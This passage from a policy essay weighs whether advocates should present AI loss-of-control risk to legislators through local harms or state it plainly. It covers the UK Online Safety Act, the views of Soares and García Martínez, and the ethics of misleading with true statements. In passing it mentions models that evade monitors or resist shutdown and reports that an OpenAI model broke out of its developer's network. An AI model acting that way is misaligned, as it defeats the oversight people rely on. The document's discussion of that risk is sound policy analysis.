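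The House member's testing amendment would require more of developers than publishing a safety plan but far less than a ban would. An advocate could therefore describe loss of control frankly and still make a request that resembles laws already in force. The member only has to accept that a serious accident is possible and that tests might prevent it, not that extinction is likely. If Wasil's meetings are a guide, the advocate should also bring the text of the amendment, because a worried member with nothing to sign or vote on will probably go back to the office's many other tasks.

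## How translation can distort the risk

An advocate who brings the House member the text of the testing amendment still has to explain its purpose. The member may accept a local reason more easily than a warning about loss of control. But a local reason can mislead the member about the danger, or lead to a law that does little to reduce it.

### Four distortions

Translation can distort a long-horizon risk in four ways:

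- Exaggeration: someone overstates the local stake. Michigan's governor, for example, claimed credit for clean energy jobs that later fell short of projections.
- Substitution: the legislator answers the local concern with a substitute measure. Voters in Perry, Ohio, now require financial guarantees from some data-centre developers, which protects taxpayers but leaves the AI models unchanged.
- Reversal: the frame leads to a remedy that makes the long-term risk worse. Talk of a race with China helped to justify an order against state AI safeguards, much as concern for solar factories led some members to vote for tariffs that could slow the spread of solar power.
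- Lapse: support ends once someone settles the local complaint. In June 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted a block on state AI laws that exempted laws protecting children and musicians but not frontier safety laws.

An advocate can exaggerate a risk without saying anything false. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a death like his can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". A rare harm can justify a law, but a legislator who hears only the story may overestimate the number of deaths and choose a remedy suited to a more common problem. The advocate could give the best available figure alongside the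 story, or say that none exists.

A local concern can replace the original risk only in part. Congress spread homeland security grants across every state, so the most likely targets received less of the money, but they still received some.

Translation does the most damage when it leads legislators to support a policy that could increase the long-term risk, such as a subsidy for faster AI development. A measure that addresses only the local concern may leave that risk unchanged.

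### The case for starting with local harms

Local harms matter in themselves. A machinist who loses a job to an AI system and a family whose child died after confiding in a chatbot both deserve a legislator's attention, whether or not anyone ever loses control of AI. An advocate who raises such cases helps the legislator, as long as the advocate would be glad to see those problems solved.

Trippenbach and colleagues also make a strategic argument in detail. They expect pressure over chatbot-related suicides to produce measures useful well beyond suicide: safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and rules on transparency and whistleblowers. A regulator that checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm needs skilled testers and a legal right to see results. It could later use both to check whether a model evades the people monitoring it.

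Proponents of this approach cite environmental policy as a precedent. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security began as separate concerns, then merged into a lasting agenda called "the environment". Proponents treat this as an analogy and do not predict that AI policy will develop the same way. They also warn that a campaign could stall at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI. Opponents might dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. To prevent this, proponents want advocates to present each local harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

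They go further and argue that action on catastrophic risk requires public pressure over everyday harms. That is hard to accept, because California's SB 53, whose findings mention loss of control, became law about six weeks before their paper appeared. Local harms did play an indirect part, since concern about children and musicians had helped stop Congress from blocking such laws.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on later extensions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law on loss of control has a 10% chance of passing and a child safety law has a 40% chance. Suppose also that the child safety law does nothing about loss of control at first, but that legislators may later extend it until it works as well as the direct law would have. If the chance of that extension is q, the child safety law does more to reduce the long-term risk only when

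0.40 × q > 0.10,

so q must be above 25%. The extension also has to arrive before the danger does. And if legislators who have passed one AI law feel that they have dealt with AI, q will be lower than it looks at the start.

### What happened to the Online Safety Act

The 2026 forum essay that argued against opening with extinction cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a more recent precedent than environmental policy. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for stricter rules, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The essay argues that Parliament responded with a law far broader than the original complaint, and that public concern for children has since protected the law from the technology lobby and let it grow. It presents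 the step from such a law to governing frontier AI as plausible but unproven.

The Online Safety Act started out broad. It became law in October 2023, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, describes its two main aims as keeping all users safe from illegal content and protecting under-18s from material that is harmful or unsuitable for their age. It applies to search engines and to services where users share content with one another. Companies must act in advance against certain "priority offences", which include terrorism and drug offences as well as child sexual abuse.

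Its designers also meant it to adapt. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records evidence given to a House of Lords inquiry by Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the government drew up the original proposals. He said the government chose a general duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts because any list would soon be out of date.

In early 2026, people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images, mostly of women and children. The regulator, Ofcom, investigated the social network X. But in February it decided not to investigate xAI, the company behind the standalone Grok app, because of a gap in the law, as CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, explains. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had already warned that the Act does not cover a chatbot if it talks only to its user, does not search several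 websites and cannot produce pornography.

Ministers promised to close the gap and proposed amendments in March, according to Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. Two laws followed on 29 April. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* links them to wider public pressure for limits on children's use of social media. One of them, the Crime and Policing Act, gives companies 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone reports that it was shared without consent, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It also gave ministers power to bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content. In November Ofcom added stronger measures against child sexual abuse material, which it announced in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

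This record supports part of the essay's argument. Parliament passed the amendments less than three months after Ofcom's decision on Grok, much faster than it could have written a new law from scratch. Support has also lasted, perhaps because nobody can settle the complaint. A utility can end a dispute over electricity bills by changing its charges, but parents will keep finding new reasons to worry about what their children see online.

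But the additions concern online content and children's access to online services, and they are still incomplete. In December the government asked for views on how to use its new power over chatbots. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says ministers will put regulations before Parliament in 2027. The rules could apply to image generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf, and providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content. Because terrorism is a priority offence, this duty could overlap with efforts to prevent catastrophic misuse. The rules would not require a developer to find out whether a model resists shutdown, and a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it privately without offering any service the Act regulates.

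A House of Commons committee had already set out, in November, what British law lacks on frontier AI. The ten gaps listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) include all four kinds of measure that Trippenbach and colleagues hoped would carry over from local harms:

| Measures expected to carry over | Gaps in UK law on frontier AI, November 2026 |
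|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Safety evidence before release; legal powers to get access to models |
| Independent audits | Independent verification of safety claims |
| Liability for harm | Liability and redress |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Compulsory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |

The committee also found no adequate power to stop a dangerous system and no adequate controls on training or on a developer's internal use of its models. Three years after Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, it had not become a law on frontier AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reached a similar view on human rights grounds, calling for a new law and a single AI regulator. That committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, so he was already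 convinced that existing law was too weak.

The AI Security Institute, the British body that does test frontier models, has a different origin. The government formed it from a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, after leading researchers and company heads had publicly warned of extinction. It relies on developers' cooperation, so the committee wants a legal right of access.

Parliament has mostly kept children's online safety and superintelligence apart. On 8 September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, made a statement to the Commons on protecting children online (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The next item of business was Sobel's superintelligence bill. The government promised new steps on online safety and rejected the bill within a week. According to Stan, Sobel's supporters were meanwhile asking the prime minister to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international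 agreement.

Regulators may also do less than a law allows. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped shape the duty of care, told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on things the Act specifically mentions, such as removing content and checking ages. Wright likewise thought the Act allowed more than Ofcom was prepared to do. If a regulator with a broad duty acts mainly on what Parliament spelled out, advocates cannot count on it to take up loss of control on its own. They would do better to get a clause on loss of control into the law at the start, even if children's safety is what gets the law passed.

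The Act's effect on its original target is also uncertain. The committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the relevant duties began. Wright replied that new harms keep appearing, so the lack of change might not mean failure, and Woods noted that enforcement had barely started. Both explanations are reasonable, but there is still little evidence that the Act has solved the problem it was written for, let alone a larger one.

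The other concern is that regulation may be too slow. If the chatbot regulations arrive in 2027 as planned, almost ten years will have passed since Molly Russell's death. If regulation took as long after Adam Raine's death in April 2025, it would arrive in 2035. The institutions might still be useful then, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

One law in one country is not enough to estimate q. Defenders of the precedent could also argue that the Act gave Britain an experienced regulator and made MPs more willing to challenge technology companies, which may help a future AI bill in ways nobody can measure. So far, though, this child safety law has spread to new services and kinds of content, with no sign that it will extend to loss of control.

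### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades. He argued against translation in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude. If an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, a legislator will treat the belief as shameful, but the legislator may take it seriously if the advocate does.

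Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he or she had much bigger worries, including AI that improved itself and wiped out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. If that is typical, advocates who translate may sometimes be giving legislators a weaker version of what they already believe. However, this is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, and Soares mentions an objection he has heard, that politicians may say what they think their supporters want to hear.

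Soares also argues that modest requests can make a grave warning less believable. His example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One of them later concluded that the bill had failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite, citing remarks by Ted Cruz and JD Vance that regulation would hold the country back against China or protect established companies. He thought these remarks showed that politicians saw an ordinary dispute over regulating an industry. He argues that the request for yearly reports looked suspicious because people who truly expected everyone to die would not ask for that.

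Soares's example is weaker than he suggests. Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on SB 1047, which Democrats passed and a Democratic governor vetoed. Besides requiring reports, the bill would have let the state sue developers whose models caused severe harm. Soares accepts that the veto fits both his own explanation and his friend's, so it cannot show which of them is right.

Nate Soares's newer evidence comes from advance readers of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. These responses suggest that blunt warnings do not put off serious people, but they fall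 well short of showing that such warnings win votes.

García Martínez supports plain speaking for a more practical reason. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Politicians talk to one another, so an advocate who gives one party a jobs argument and the other a security argument will eventually seem inconsistent to both. She adds that if an advocate has to change the message to please someone, that person has never heard the real problem and cannot help solve it.

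Her rule still allows some translation. She chooses explanations and examples she expects a particular listener to find convincing, and she advises advocates to decide which parts of a policy they can give up. She compares those parts to a windowsill, and the essential parts to whatever holds up the building. By this standard, an advocate could open with the hospital for one member and federal contracts for another, as long as both heard the same account of the danger and the same request.

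### How a direct statement can mislead

A blunt warning can also distort the risk, usually by making it sound more certain than experts think it is. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is alarming for any technology, but it also means that around half or more put the chance below 10%. A legislator who concludes that scientists expect AI to kill everyone has misunderstood them as badly as one who concludes that the main danger is higher electricity bills.

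García Martínez advises advocates to be open about how certain they are, and argues that competence earns more trust than confidence. Yet in the same essay she writes, without qualification, that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Many researchers share her fear that nobody knows how to do this today. Saying it cannot be done at all is a much stronger claim, and an advocate who made it to the House member would need to add that experts disagree.

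Soares recommends asking sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers do not. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. But Soares himself believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and not all of those authorities share that view. Their agreement that the risk deserves attention therefore does not support his estimate of its size.

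A direct statement can also exaggerate what a measure would do. An advocate who says "AI could end humanity, so support this amendment" implies that the amendment would meaningfully reduce that risk. If it only funds a few testers who can't delay a release, the legislator has heard the advocate's true reason but may still have backed a weak measure in place of one that would address the risk.

Advocates still need not be timid. MIRI says that Soares uses "cowardice" to mean leaving things out, and that tone is a separate matter, since arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. An advocate can say that AI might cause human extinction, that respected researchers differ widely on the odds, and that the advocate thinks the odds are high. The member could repeat each of these plain statements without later having to withdraw it.

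### Choosing a true reason and misleading someone

Every briefing leaves something out. A member with twenty minutes cannot hear every argument for the testing amendment, so omitting some is not dishonest in itself. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes some omissions dishonest.

An advocate who says nothing false can still do wrong by misleading the member. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading people with true statements is, in most situations, no better than lying to them. For example, an advocate might tell the member that criminals shut down the local hospital last year and that AI systems can now hack into networks. Both statements could be true, but the member will probably conclude that AI caused the shutdown. If the advocate knows that it did not and leaves the member with that impression, having said only true things is a poor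 defence.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) argues that one person manipulates another by trying to make the other's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator regards as ideal. On this account, manipulation need not involve false beliefs. Suppose an advocate believes that extinction is by far the most important reason to test AI but tries to get a legislator to think mainly about power bills. This may count as manipulation even if every figure about the bills is correct, because the advocate is steering the legislator's attention away from what the advocate considers most important.

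An advocate can defend raising a harm to a local hospital if that harm really deserves the legislator's attention. Legislators are supposed to care about their constituents' hospital, so an advocate who believes the harm matters and mentions it because it is relevant to the legislator's job is not trying to make the legislator reason badly. This defense fails if the advocate privately sees the hospital only as a way to get the legislator interested in long-term risk.

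Legislators also do not need to agree on why they support a measure. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with deep disagreements often accept the same practical result for different reasons, and that this helps a diverse society function. One member may vote for testing to protect hospitals and another to prevent extinction, and neither has deceived anyone. The problem arises when an advocate hides a reason that would change what the legislator is willing to accept.

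Immanuel Kant offered a way to check for this in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it depends on keeping its principle secret. García Martínez's rule about repeatable arguments applies much the same idea to a briefing. An advocate can imagine telling the member, "I mentioned the hospital first because I thought you would listen to that." The choice was ordinary tact if the member would not mind hearing this, but something worse if the member would feel tricked. Kant recognised that openness alone does not make an action right, because powerful people can announce an unjust plan without fear. A lobbyist could likewise make a bad argument openly.

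### Loss of control in four translations

These ideas lead to five questions about any local argument. In the following example, which uses invented local facts, an advocate wants a House member to support tests of whether a frontier model evades its monitors or resists shutdown. The advocate considers four topics to open with: a cyberattack on the district's hospital, rising power bills, job losses, and safety terms in federal contracts.

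| | Hospital cyberattack | Power bills | Job losses | Federal contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy it suggests | Testing models' hacking ability | Charging data centres for new power lines | Retraining | Testing models for control before agencies buy them |
| Is the local claim true at its stated size? | Only if the advocate describes AI's part accurately | For $4 of a $20 rise | For about 2,600 jobs, but not 41,000 | Yes, for local offices that use the model |
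| Does it share a cause with loss of control? | In part: hacking ability | Hardly | In part: more capable AI | Yes: a model that ignores instructions |
| Would the remedy still reduce the risk if someone solved the complaint another way? | Somewhat | No | No | Yes, for developers that want the contracts |
| Could the advocate repeat the argument to any audience? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Has the legislator heard the long-term reason? | Only if the advocate adds it | Only if the advocate adds it | Only if the advocate adds it | Yes, if the contract terms name it |

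Suppose the hospital's attackers got in with a stolen password and used AI only to write a convincing email. The advocate cannot then say that AI shut the hospital, but can say that AI is making such attacks easier and that tests would measure by how much. Hacking ability connects the attack to loss of control, because a system would need similar skills to break out of its developer's network, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. But people chose to attack the hospital, whereas in a loss of control no one intends what the system does. Tests of hacking ability would therefore address only part of the long-term risk, though they would still be useful even if the hospital improved its passwords and backups.

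The claim about power bills gets both the size and the cause of the charge wrong. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for the half-built data centre and recovers a tenth of that each year from its 600,000 customers. Each customer pays $50 a year, or about $4 a month. If bills have risen by $20 a month, most of the increase comes from something else, such as the price of gas. A data centre that stored only medical records would add the same $4. If the utility billed the developer instead, residents would no longer have a complaint, but the AI model would be unchanged. An engineer from the utility could therefore refute an advocate who told residents that testing AI would lower their bills.

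Job loss is more closely linked to the long-term risk, since the same progress that lets AI replace office workers may eventually let it do AI research. But testing a model for control saves no jobs. It could even eliminate some, because employers may adopt AI sooner once they trust it. The advocate might end up telling the union at the car-parts plant that testing protects workers, and telling the managers that it lets them automate safely. The advocate can still support retraining as a separate request. The figure of 2,600 comes from the earlier estimate of what the exposure map could mean for the district, and it too depends on invented adoption rates.

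Federal contracts are the least dramatic topic to open with, but they hold up best under questioning. If the district's Social Security office uses an AI system to answer letters, it matters to claimants whether the system follows its instructions. A model that ignores its instructions there without any obvious sign has a small version of the fault that could lead to a loss of control, so the same tests can detect both. The contract can also address the long-term concern directly by requiring evidence that the model accepts correction and shutdown. The main weakness of this approach is that developers can avoid the tests by not selling to the government.

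The right response to a bad answer depends on the question. An advocate should drop a claim that is false or that must be kept from some audiences. If the remedy would not reduce the long-term risk, the advocate can keep the local argument but must also ask for something else. If the legislator has not heard the long-term reason, the advocate can explain it in the same meeting.

That omission matters most once bargaining starts. A committee chair might offer to keep the tests of hacking ability if the amendment's supporters drop the tests for evading monitors. A member who knows only about the hospital would probably accept, believing the important tests remained. To prevent this, the advocate needs to have explained beforehand that the same skills could help an AI system escape human control, that experts disagree about how likely this is, and that the tests for evading monitors are the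 ones that check for it.
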